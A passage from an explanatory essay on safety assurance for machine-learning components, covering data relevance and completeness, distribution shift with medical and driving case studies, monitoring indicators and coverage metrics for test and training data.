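| Nobody has validated the data | Make additional checks; give guidance on labelling |
| The data do not represent the real world | Justify how the team acquired them; compare the distributions of features |
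| The distributions shift over time | Reassess the data regularly; keep collecting |

Naming the doubts is useful, but the responses are only a few words long and can raise new doubts. For example, augmenting the data could mean adding synthetic rain, which may not resemble real rain closely enough. Bloomfield and colleagues also name as defeaters poisoned datasets and irrelevant features that dominate the algorithm, such as the snow in pictures of wolves, but neither has its own entry in their summary table.

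A safety case can easily assert its data claim without supporting it, as the sample claims from Bloomfield and colleagues show. These include the claims that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images containing them, and that the traffic lights in the dataset are representative of those in the operating environment. The second claim is given no supporting argument. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that their sample claims are rather speculative, but a real safety case would need that argument, because without it the 87% figure is little evidence of how well the detector would work in the operating environment.

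### Checking an assumption on the road

UL 4600 also requires monitoring after deployment. A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim or an assumption in the safety case. According to Wagner and Carlan, teams generally collect evidence before an assessment to support a claim, whereas an SPI detects situations in which the claim might be false. Lagging indicators, such as crashes and near hits, measure harm or something close to it. Leading indicators, such as the rate of perception failures, can give earlier warning. In its slides on the standard, Edge Case Research (2020) lists whether field data look as expected as one question for indicators, and training data as one thing a team may need to fix after an alert.

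Suppose the team building the stop-sign detector collected its images in winter and early spring. Leaves or branches cover part of the sign in 4% of the images, and the safety case assumes the same rate on the road. The detector misses the sign in 2% of the images where it is clear and 30% of those where it is partly covered. Overall, it should miss the sign in 3.1% of images, which is within the 5% that the safety requirement allows.

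The team uses the share of partly covered signs as an indicator, with a threshold of 6%. Every week, reviewers check a random sample of frames recorded within 80 metres of mapped stop signs. In June the share reaches 9%. The detector now misses the sign in about 4.5% of frames, which still meets the requirement, but it would fail if the share of covered signs reached 11%. The team has some time to collect summer images and retrain, and could meanwhile keep the cars off the most overgrown roads.

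This design needs the map because the detector misses mostly partly covered signs. If the team counted only the signs it found, the 9% would appear as 6.6%, barely enough to trigger the alert. An indicator meant to test an assumption about data should therefore depend as little as possible on the model trained on those data.

Wagner and Carlan want every indicator satisfied before a vehicle enters service, but acknowledge that confidence is low at that stage because there is so little data. They also warn developers not to set low initial targets in the expectation that later updates will fix the faults. Leading indicators can cover only assumptions that somebody has written down, so if nobody had thought about leaves, the first sign of trouble might have been a near hit at a junction.

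### What an assessor can challenge

An assessor reading an AMLAS argument knows where each claim about the data should be. If the team has not explained why its camera images are relevant, the diagram has a gap, and if the team has explained it, the assessor can challenge the explanation. A problem outside the four properties, such as a biased system for reporting near misses, is harder to challenge. UL 4600 makes such an omission easier to challenge, because the assessor can point to the topic in the standard and ask where the safety case deals with it. But UL 4600 lets a team arrange its argument as it likes, so the assessor may have to search several branches to find the support for a single claim about training data.

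UL 4600 and AMLAS work well together because a team can use UL 4600 to look for missing topics and AMLAS to organise the argument about each learned component. The team could also use ISO/PAS 8800, an automotive specification for the safety of artificial intelligence.

A long list of prompts invites box-ticking. A team could write "rain: see dataset report" beside a prompt, and the assessment might not catch it. Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) explains that the independent assessor may work for the developer and primarily audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The substantive technical assessment draws on expertise within the development team. The assessor might therefore confirm that the dataset report exists and covers rain, while the people who chose the images judge whether there are enough of them. Outsiders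 may be unable to check either point, because the developer need not publish the safety case.

Defenders of the standard can reply that it demands more than ticking off a list. UL requires an argument that the risk is acceptable, describes the lists of prompts as non-exhaustive and expects teams to add to them. UL also acknowledged, in a statement quoted in The Robot Report's *UL publishes first autonomous vehicle drone standard*, that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle, but said that it promotes more rigorous engineering.

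The reply is convincing about what the standard demands, but much less so about what a busy team will do. Indicators are the better safeguard against box-ticking. The entry "Rain: see dataset report" contains nothing to measure, whereas a month of weather records could disprove the claim that "heavy rain accounts for at most 5% of driving time". An assessor who suspects box-ticking could start by asking which of the team's statements about its data have indicators.

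## Relevance: data from one place, use in another

Data can count as relevant under AMLAS because it comes from the right environment and equipment, yet not be the representative sample that Salay and colleagues' crash calculation assumes. Suppose the stop-sign team mounts the production camera on the production car and drives around the British town where the service will launch, but only on weekday mornings in May. Every image is relevant, but the sample has no dusk or frost and more school traffic than an average hour, so the error rate on it may differ considerably from the rate in service.

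Learning theory also assumes the stronger property. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, points out that the theory gives statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If operational inputs cluster in a region that the training data barely cover, the error can be arbitrarily large. The National Academies regard distribution changes as inevitable in real applications.

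### Three kinds of shift

Let $p(x, y)$ be the probability of meeting input $x$ together with correct output $y$. It factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y).$$

A distribution shift is any difference in $p(x, y)$ between the data and operation. Its three standard kinds differ in which factor changes.

| Shift | What changes | Medical example | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
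| Covariate shift | The inputs, $p(x)$, while the correct output for each input stays the same | A new laboratory stains tissue a darker pink | Snow covers the verges, but a stop sign is still a stop sign |
| Label shift | The frequency of each output, $p(y)$, while each class looks the same as before | Pneumonia is common at one hospital and rare at another | The school holidays end and more children cross the road |
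| Concept shift | The rule that links an input to its correct output | A hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis | A round sign reading "50" means 50 km/h in Germany and 50 mph in Britain |

Label shift also alters $p(y \mid x)$. For example, a faint shadow on a lung is more likely to be pneumonia where pneumonia is common. This change follows from the new label frequencies by Bayes' rule, so a team that knows those frequencies can correct for it by reweighting. Under concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes in ways that don't follow from the label frequencies, so knowing them doesn't help.

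Moving a model to a new place usually changes several things at once. A new hospital tends to have a different scanner, sicker patients and different diagnostic practices. Medicine has the best record of how such moves affect models, because hospitals keep labelled data and researchers can test a model from one hospital on data from another.

### Chest X-rays at three hospital groups

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on data from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They tested each network on new patients from the same source (internal) and from elsewhere (external). They measured performance by the area under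 the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Training data | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant. The single-source models' drops in Indiana were not, but this lack of significance is only weak evidence that those models perform as well there as at their original sites. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the NIH model there ran from 0.644 to 0.807.

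The model trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The pooled score was higher because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital itself helped predict the diagnosis. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the pooled set. A network can apply such a rule if it can recognise the hospital, and a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was correct on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Relying on such a clue is called shortcut learning.

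To check the explanation, the team built artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its internal test. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the model scored higher on the internal test but not in Indiana.

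Adding a second hospital is normally a good way to make data more relevant, and it may have been here, since the joint model scored highest of the three in Indiana. But it also made the internal score much more misleading. A safety case that cited 0.931 would have been worse than one that cited scores for the two hospitals separately.

Even without any shortcut, the difference in pneumonia frequency would change how often an alarm is correct. If a detector caught 90% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flagged 10% of other patients, about 82% of its alarms would be correct at Mount Sinai and about 10% at NIH.

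The three sources also labelled their images differently. Curators in Indiana read the radiologists' reports, while NIH and Mount Sinai each used a different program to extract diagnoses from the text. Part of each drop in performance on external data may therefore be concept shift, but the study's results don't show how much.

### Tissue slides from an unseen hospital

*WILDS* (2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets for testing models under realistic shifts. One of them, Camelyon17, contains small image patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to decide whether a patch contains tumour. None of the training data comes from the test hospital. Half of the patches in every split show tumour, which removes label shift by design. Earlier work on similar data suggests that most of the remaining difference between hospitals comes from how laboratories stain their slides.

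Standard models averaged 93.2% accuracy on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the unseen one. Three training methods designed to make models robust to such shifts did no better there, scoring between 59.5% and 68.4%. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) trained many kinds of model on the same data and found that those with 95% internal accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% at the unseen hospital. A verification team with only internal data could therefore have the same evidence for two models, even if one would do no better than guessing at a new hospital.

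These figures show how far performance can fall but not how often it does, because WILDS chose datasets with large drops and left out real shifts that caused little harm. WILDS also warns that a gap between two test sets may partly reflect a difference in difficulty, since tumours may be harder to see at the fifth hospital. The fair comparison is with a model that had training data from the new site. WILDS could not make this comparison for Camelyon17, but it did for pictures of wheat from new countries. A model with some training images from those countries scored 63.3% and one without them scored 49.6%, so the lack of those images lowered the score by 13.7 points.

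For a safety case, the size of a drop in performance matters more than its cause, because a detector that performs too poorly is unsafe whatever the reason. The team still needs to know the cause to decide what to do next, since more local data will not fix images that nobody could read.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many US hospitals, built a model that uses those records to warn of sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals then installed the model.

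Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) measured an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals. At the alert setting studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. About one in eight alerted patients had sepsis.

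Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives and suit doctors and nurses. It would, but raising the threshold could not reduce the 67% miss rate, and it would not change the AUC, which does not depend on any one threshold.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave a better defence of Epic in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. He explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. His team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and discarded alerts that came after clinicians had acted. He thought Epic's analysis answered a less useful question, but did not think it was wrong. Much of the fall from Epic's figures may therefore be concept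 shift, which would have appeared even if Michigan's patients had been identical to Epic's.

Where a model is used also matters. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies of the sepsis model and found an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The review also found that Epic's index for predicting a patient's deterioration performed about as well as the vendor reported, with an AUC of 0.79 across seven studies and 0.80 in Epic's own tests.

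Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
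| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerted patients who have sepsis, at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This is a clear improvement on the first version, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four places, but the differences between hospitals are still large. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, and it could not tell this from Emory's results. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those they develop on the ward. In Emory's data, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% in Michigan's.

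Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study excluded people who became septic in that window (last row of the table). Counting them as misses would lower Michigan's detection rate from 60% to about 42%.

Some models perform well at new sites. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a model from Duke University's health system in four emergency departments run by Summa Health. Across 205,005 encounters, the AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960. This may be partly because Duke had also used the model in an emergency department, so the type of care was the same. A review of sepsis treatment, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, describes such results as uncommon and transfer between sites as the main obstacle.

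A model can also perform worse on newer data from the same place. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays on two datasets from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the original set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on one that ran until January 2022.

### Eye scans in Thai clinics

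Google's system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, appears to have had strong evidence of relevance. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the algorithm on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, so the patients and country matched the intended use. But all the images were "gradable", meaning good enough to read.

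Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then watched and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. The model rejected images below a set quality, and clinic conditions often produced such images. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reported that the model rejected more than a fifth of images, partly because of poor lighting. Patients whose images failed had to visit a specialist elsewhere on another day. Each image had to go to a remote computer, so slow internet connections added delays. One nurse recalled screening only ten patients in two hours.

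Refusing to judge a bad image is cautious, and nothing here shows that the system misread the images it accepted. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later report of a trial with 7,651 patients in the Thai screening programme, found 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease, with specialists checking every image. The failure was in coverage, because rejected images got no result. If a system catches 95% of diseased eyes in readable images but rejects 21% of all images, it correctly flags only about 75% of the diseased eyes that nurses photograph. Finding disease in the rejected cases depends on patients making a second trip.

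A team can guard against this gap by writing the relevance requirement to cover all the images the equipment will deliver, including any that people later discard. The same rule would have included Michigan's first-hour patients in the count.

### Evidence for a relevance claim

Teams usually support relevance with provenance, such as the use of the same camera model or a hospital with similar patients. Provenance is easy to document, but it does not guarantee relevance, even when it is as good as it was for the Thai images. Measuring whether the data resemble the inputs the component will receive provides stronger evidence.

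The simplest measurement compares summaries of the inputs, such as brightness, patient age or the share of frames with rain. Zech and colleagues report a mean age of 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH, a large enough difference to justify caution about moving a model between them. A team can also test whether two samples of a feature plausibly come from the same distribution. With very large samples, such tests detect differences too small to matter. If the team tests only one feature at a time, it will miss differences in how features combine. For example, two datasets may each have 10% night images and 10% rain images, but only one may include images of rain at night.

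A classifier can be used to compare the development data with data from the target site across all input features at once. The team trains it on unlabelled inputs from both sources to predict which source each input came from, then tests it on inputs it has not seen. If it does no better than chance, the two sets are similar, at least as far as that classifier can detect.

The result has an exact interpretation in an ideal case. Suppose the two sources contribute equally and the best possible classifier is right with probability $a$. Then

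$$d = 2a - 1$$

is the total variation distance between the two input distributions, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of inputs. If the correct output for each input is the same in both places, a model's error rate cannot differ between them by more than $d$. With $a = 0.52$, for instance, the limit is four percentage points. That is not very reassuring for the stop-sign detector. A miss rate of 3% in the data could be 7% on the road, where the requirement allows 5%.

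The team estimates the distance using the classifier it managed to train, which is weaker than the best possible one. A weaker classifier can miss differences between the datasets, so the true distance may be larger than the estimate.

A classifier that separates the datasets easily does not by itself refute the relevance claim. The network that recognised hospitals puts $d$ above 0.999, which leaves almost any fall in performance possible, yet the NIH model's AUC fell by only 0.055 at Mount Sinai. Some of the clues to a hospital's identity, such as the letter that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left or right, have little to do with disease. Easy separation is therefore a reason to find out which clues the classifier used.

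All of these comparisons use inputs alone, so they cannot detect concept shift. If a hospital redefines sepsis, its patient records can stay the same while the correct outputs change. German and British "50" signs may pass every similarity test, but the British sign is in miles per hour, so a car that learned the German meaning would drive at 50 km/h where the limit is about 80 km/h.

Only target-site inputs with correct labels can expose a changed rule. This is the strongest evidence for relevance, but it has weaknesses of its own:

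- Rare events leave few positive cases, as in Indiana, and the estimate is then very uncertain.
- The labels must follow the definition that matters at the target site. Testing Epic's first model against billing codes in Michigan would have repeated the vendor's question.
- The model can influence its own labels. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. They found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to the new version, which eases the worry without removing it.
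- The result applies to the period of the test, as the two COVID-19 datasets show.

In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) suggest breaking each general concern about a learned component into requirements that a reviewer can mark true or false, often with a threshold. The stop-sign team might replace "the images are sufficiently representative" with "the detector finds at least 95% of signs in 2,000 labelled frames from the launch town, recorded by the production camera within the past six months". Schnitzer and colleagues caution that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence about the whole system, so they want safety, AI and domain experts to discuss the evidence together. The 2,000 frames would also need to show many different signs, since repeated views of one sign are hardly separate tests.

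### Validating again at every site

Each site can test the model on its own cases, and retrain it if the results are poor, instead of relying on an argument that data from elsewhere is relevant. Patel and colleagues and Wong and colleagues both recommend this kind of local validation. Skipping it is hard to defend when the same product's scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals.

The evidence that local tuning removes the problem is weaker. Epic's second version did better than the first everywhere, but Epic also changed the type of model when it added tuning, and Wong and colleagues had no untuned version for comparison. All four health systems had tuned the second version, and its AUC still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across them.

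Local validation also takes more work than it sounds. Measuring a detection rate of 60% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 370 sepsis cases. At the rates in the 2026 study, MetroHealth would need about 11 weeks to see that many and Oregon about 12. If the vendor updated the model twice a year, either would spend over 40% of its time on a version it had not finished validating. Epic reports that 95 organisations use the model, and each would have to repeat the validation. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without any internal validation.

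Sepsis labels are relatively easy to obtain because a program can derive them from patient records. The 2019 Thai validation, by contrast, needed a panel of retinal specialists to settle the correct grades. Few small clinics could arrange such a panel once, let alone after every update.

Retraining brings further work because the retrained model is a new model, and results for the old one no longer count as evidence about it. The old model may also have influenced the site's recent data. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, a report on Duke's deployment, warns that alerts prompt treatment for patients who never develop sepsis, and that any retraining must account for this feedback.

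Some methods adapt a model to a new site without labels, for example by training it on its own predictions there. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that this improved results on the Camelyon17 hospital shift, but not on satellite images or microscope images of cells, where the test data mixed many sources. Such adaptation could save a good deal of labelling during development. The safety case would still need labels to show that the adaptation had worked, and training a model on its own outputs cannot reveal that the correct outputs have changed.

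A sensible division of labour is for the vendor to show that the model works at several varied sites, and for each new site to run a smaller check before it turns on the alerts. The safety case would then name the sites where its claim holds and make the local check a condition of use anywhere else. Even the smaller check needs people who can do it, and the hospitals with the fewest such people may well be least like those in the vendor's data.

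For cars, the idea of a site is less clear. A hospital has an address, but a car can pass through several towns in a morning, and nobody will validate its detector separately in each one. Dietterich proposes to collect data scenario by scenario, aiming for accuracy that does not depend on how often each scenario occurs. If scenario $c$ has error rate $e_c$ and occurs with probability $p_c$, the overall error rate satisfies

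$$\sum_c p_c\, e_c \le \max_c e_c.$$

A detector that misses at most 3% of signs in every scenario therefore misses at most 3% overall, whether a town has ten rainy days a year or two hundred. This bound doesn't depend on how often each scenario occurs, which removes a large part of the difficulty. But it requires the list of scenarios to cover everything the car will meet, and each $e_c$ to stay the same from town to town. A new style of street lamp could change an $e_c$ without adding a scenario to the list.

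## Completeness: covering the conditions of the operating domain

Completeness under AMLAS, like Dietterich's bound, is only as good as the list it is based on. To check completeness, a team can pick conditions such as rain and fog, divide each into a few values, and build a grid with a cell for every combination of values. The team then sorts the images into the cells and looks for empty ones. The share of cells that contain images is a coverage metric.

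A full grid is good evidence only if the team chose the conditions that affect the model, divided them finely enough that the model behaves similarly throughout each cell, and has enough images in each cell to show how it behaves there. Counting the filled cells does not show whether any of these assumptions is true.

### The size of the stop-sign grid

The six conditions in the AMLAS stop-sign example (rain, fog and glare angle with four values each; ambient light, obscuration and damage with three) give a grid of

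$$4^3 \times 3^3 = 1{,}728$$

cells. Paterson and colleagues want the conditions to appear in the samples for every class, so a hundred kinds of sign would need 172,800 cells.

Their requirement DR5 covers only "viable" combinations, which lets the team exclude impossible ones. Each exclusion needs its own argument. For example, if the team ruled out glare in the dark because the sun has set, it would remove 432 cells. But headlights can dazzle a camera at night, so some of those cells may describe scenes that the car will meet.

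Data from ordinary driving will not fill the remaining gaps. If the worst value of each of the six conditions occurred in 5% of frames, independently of the others, all six would occur together in one frame in 64 million.

### Pairs and triples instead of whole cells

Software testers have long had the same problem with programs that take many inputs. Their remedy, combinatorial testing, is to cover every combination of any $t$ conditions instead of every combination of all of them. With $t = 2$, heavy rain has to appear with each level of fog and with each glare angle, but not with each level of fog at each glare angle. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the $t$-way coverage of a dataset $D$ as

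$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|},$$

where $D^t$ is the set of $t$-way combinations that appear in $D$ and $U^t$ is the set of all valid ones. If every combination is valid, the stop-sign conditions give these totals:

| To cover every | Combinations | Images needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Single value | 21 | 4 |
| Pair of values | 183 | 16 |
| Triple of values | 847 | 64 |
| Cell of the grid | 1,728 | 1,728 |

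Covering every pair takes at least 16 images, because rain and fog alone have 16 pairs of values and an image can show only one of those pairs. About twenty well-chosen images can cover all 183 pairs while filling only about 1% of the cells. The saving grows with the number of conditions. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) gives the example of 20 conditions with three values each, which produce 3,486,784,401 cells but only 1,710 pairs.

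This saving is useful only if most failures require just a few conditions to coincide, as they usually do in conventional software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies of real programs in which tests of two- to four-way combinations could find more than 90% of failures. Covering only pairs is the weakest option in that range, and coverage falls quickly as $t$ rises. According to figures collected by NIST, the US measurement institute, one test suite for a spacecraft component covered 96% of pairs but only 47% of six-way combinations.

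Combinatorial testing also assumes that a combination which can cause a failure does so every time. If a program crashes whenever fog is high and the wipers are off, one test with that pair reveals the fault. But a detector might miss only 20% of signs in those conditions, so a test with one image would probably not reveal the fault. Similarly, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that a model learns through repetition, so a combination that appears once in the training data may not influence it at all. They therefore measured how often each combination appeared. In their pilot study with several classical learning algorithms, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and more data did not necessarily remove the effect.

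### Drawing up the list and searching it for gaps

Situation coverage is the share of possible external situations that a set of tests includes. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) illustrates the motive with the example of overtaking an over-wide vehicle. If no requirement mentions this case and no code handles it, neither requirements coverage nor code coverage will lead a tester to try it. A grid of situations might, if vehicle width is one of its conditions. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a test generator that counts how often it has produced each situation and favours the less frequent ones in the next batch. A literature review, *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), found the approach in only 6 of 26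 publications.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies situation coverage to cameras that have deteriorated or work in poor conditions. The paper starts with thirty sources of trouble and excludes those that affect only the frame rate or drop frames. Its table has 22 factors in five groups, including manufacturing variation, ageing and usage. Each factor has two or three states, so a lens scratch can be absent, low or high. Removing contradictory combinations leaves five grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows. Each row describes a set of conditions in which the detector must still meet its performance requirement.

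The five grids have a manageable 252 rows in total because they stay separate. Crossing them would give more than 80 million rows. But with separate grids, no row combines lens scratches, which are in the usage grid, with low light, which is in the environment grid, even though headlights flare across a scratched lens at night. Shahbeigi and colleagues offer this as a proposal, report no experiments, and leave the choice of the most critical rows to future work.

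A flat list of conditions also cannot express how things in a scene relate to each other. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that an operating domain is too complex even for tree-like lists. One alternative is an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. An ontology for road scenes might include the facts that a tree can stand in front of a sign and that some trees have leaves only in summer. A program could then derive that leaves might hide a sign in summer. *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (2023) cites ontologies for traffic scenes, unusual driving scenarios and dataset design, while *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) uses emergency vehicle detection as its case study. A program can combine the facts in an ontology in ways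 that the people who wrote it had not considered, but it will not derive cases that depend on something they left out, such as trees.

Once the team has a list, it can look for gaps. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) proposes deriving the scenarios first, comparing existing datasets with them, and then planning recordings of whatever is missing. It includes the sensor configuration in a dataset's description because the sensors determine what the data can show.

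Database researchers have found a compact way to report gaps. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) defines a pattern as a choice of values for some attributes, with the others left free. A pattern is uncovered if fewer than $\tau$ records match it. An uncovered pattern is *maximal* if freeing any one of its values gives a pattern with enough records. Suppose $\tau$ is 30, and the stop-sign team has 400 images in the dark, 200 in heavy fog and 3 in both. Then "dark and heavy fog" is a maximal uncovered pattern, and reporting it replaces a list of 144 separate cells. In the worst case, the number of maximal uncovered patterns still grows too fast for any efficient algorithm to list them all, but they are usually far fewer than the uncovered patterns. In *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues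 (2021) extended the search to attributes, such as age, that have no ready-made categories.

### Whether higher coverage predicts fewer failures

Cody and colleagues trained a network on upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dense the ink is, and a region assigned using a second network that compresses images. They counted an image as covered if every pair of its feature values had occurred in training. At 45 degrees, accuracy was 49% on the covered images and 18% on the others, and it was higher on the covered images at every angle. This is good evidence that coverage can identify difficult inputs.

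The experiment by Cody and colleagues is much weaker evidence that a coverage figure for a whole dataset predicts performance. They also measured the share of pairs in the rotated images that were missing from the training images, which is the figure a safety case would naturally cite. That share rose only from 7% at 15 degrees to 9% at 90 degrees, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Accuracy did track the share of pairs in the upright images that were missing from the rotated ones.

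Wan and Wang (2026) test this more directly in *M³-Test*. They gave four models 1,500 questions about images, distorted the image in five ways and the wording in five ways, each at four strengths, and ran all 400 combinations of an image distortion with a wording distortion. For the two Qwen models, 26–29% of the questions that had survived each distortion on its own failed under at least one combination. Because they had the complete results, they could calculate how many of these vulnerable questions a smaller test suite would have found.

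| How 25 tests per question were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| To cover every pair of values (average of 64 suites) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest distortions first | 65% | 68% |
| In an order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

Pairwise coverage therefore did better than random choice but missed almost half of the vulnerable questions. All 64 pairwise suites had 100% pairwise coverage, so an assessor could not have distinguished them by that figure alone, but they differed widely in how many vulnerable questions they found. On Qwen2.5-VL, the worst suite found 41% and the best found 61%.

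These models are fairly small and the distortions are artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to a sign detector. It probably still holds that the locations of past failures are a better guide than even coverage, which is a reason to keep detailed test results from earlier versions of a model.

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) found support for the assumption that low-order combinations matter most. They distorted inputs to five image and language classifiers, and used tests with one or two distortions to predict accuracy under three or four. The aggregate error was below 7%, and the method saved 60–80% of the computation. However, their predictions are averages over many inputs, which can hide weaknesses on individual ones. When Wan and Wang looked at individual questions, fewer than 0.6% of the Qwen models' joint tests failed, yet more than a quarter of the questions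 had a weakness. A stop-sign team could use such predictions to decide where to test next, but not to replace the tests, because an error near 7% is larger than the 5% of misses that SR1 allows.

### Conditions nobody listed

The stop-sign table has no entry for distance, although SR1 applies to every frame within 80 metres. A team could fill all 1,728 cells with pictures taken 15 metres from the sign and learn nothing about signs at 70 metres. The table also omits snow, although it includes rain and fog. A reviewer would probably catch these omissions, but others are much harder to see.

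*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for unlabelled subgroups of a class, on which a model may perform badly. Its most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube visible on the X-ray, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The patients without drains had not yet been treated, so the model performed worst on those who most needed a diagnosis.

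The dataset could have filled every cell in a grid of age groups, sexes and scanner types without revealing this problem, since patients with and without drains could share every cell. A radiologist found it by looking through the model's errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried labelling a longer list of subgroups in advance. For hip fractures, this showed that a model that caught 98.1% of all fractures caught 90.0% of the subtle ones. They point out that a longer list does not protect against subgroups its author leaves out.

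Automatic methods depend less on foresight. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the X-rays by the model's internal features, drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The same method did not usefully separate the subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because training tends to make a network's features less sensitive to nuisance differences, such as those in how a machine acquired an image, so the features may no longer show them. Sorting by recorded patient details doesn't help with those differences either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important failures do not always follow the available metadata.

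All of these searches need examples of the subgroup in the test data. If every pneumothorax patient in the collection had already had a drain, the radiologist would have had no errors to notice.

The experiment with rotated digits shows that a coverage result can depend heavily on one entry in the list. When Cody and colleagues left out the feature based on the compressing network, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared. The remaining features hardly change when a digit is rotated, so a team that had listed only those could have reported high coverage at every angle while accuracy collapsed.

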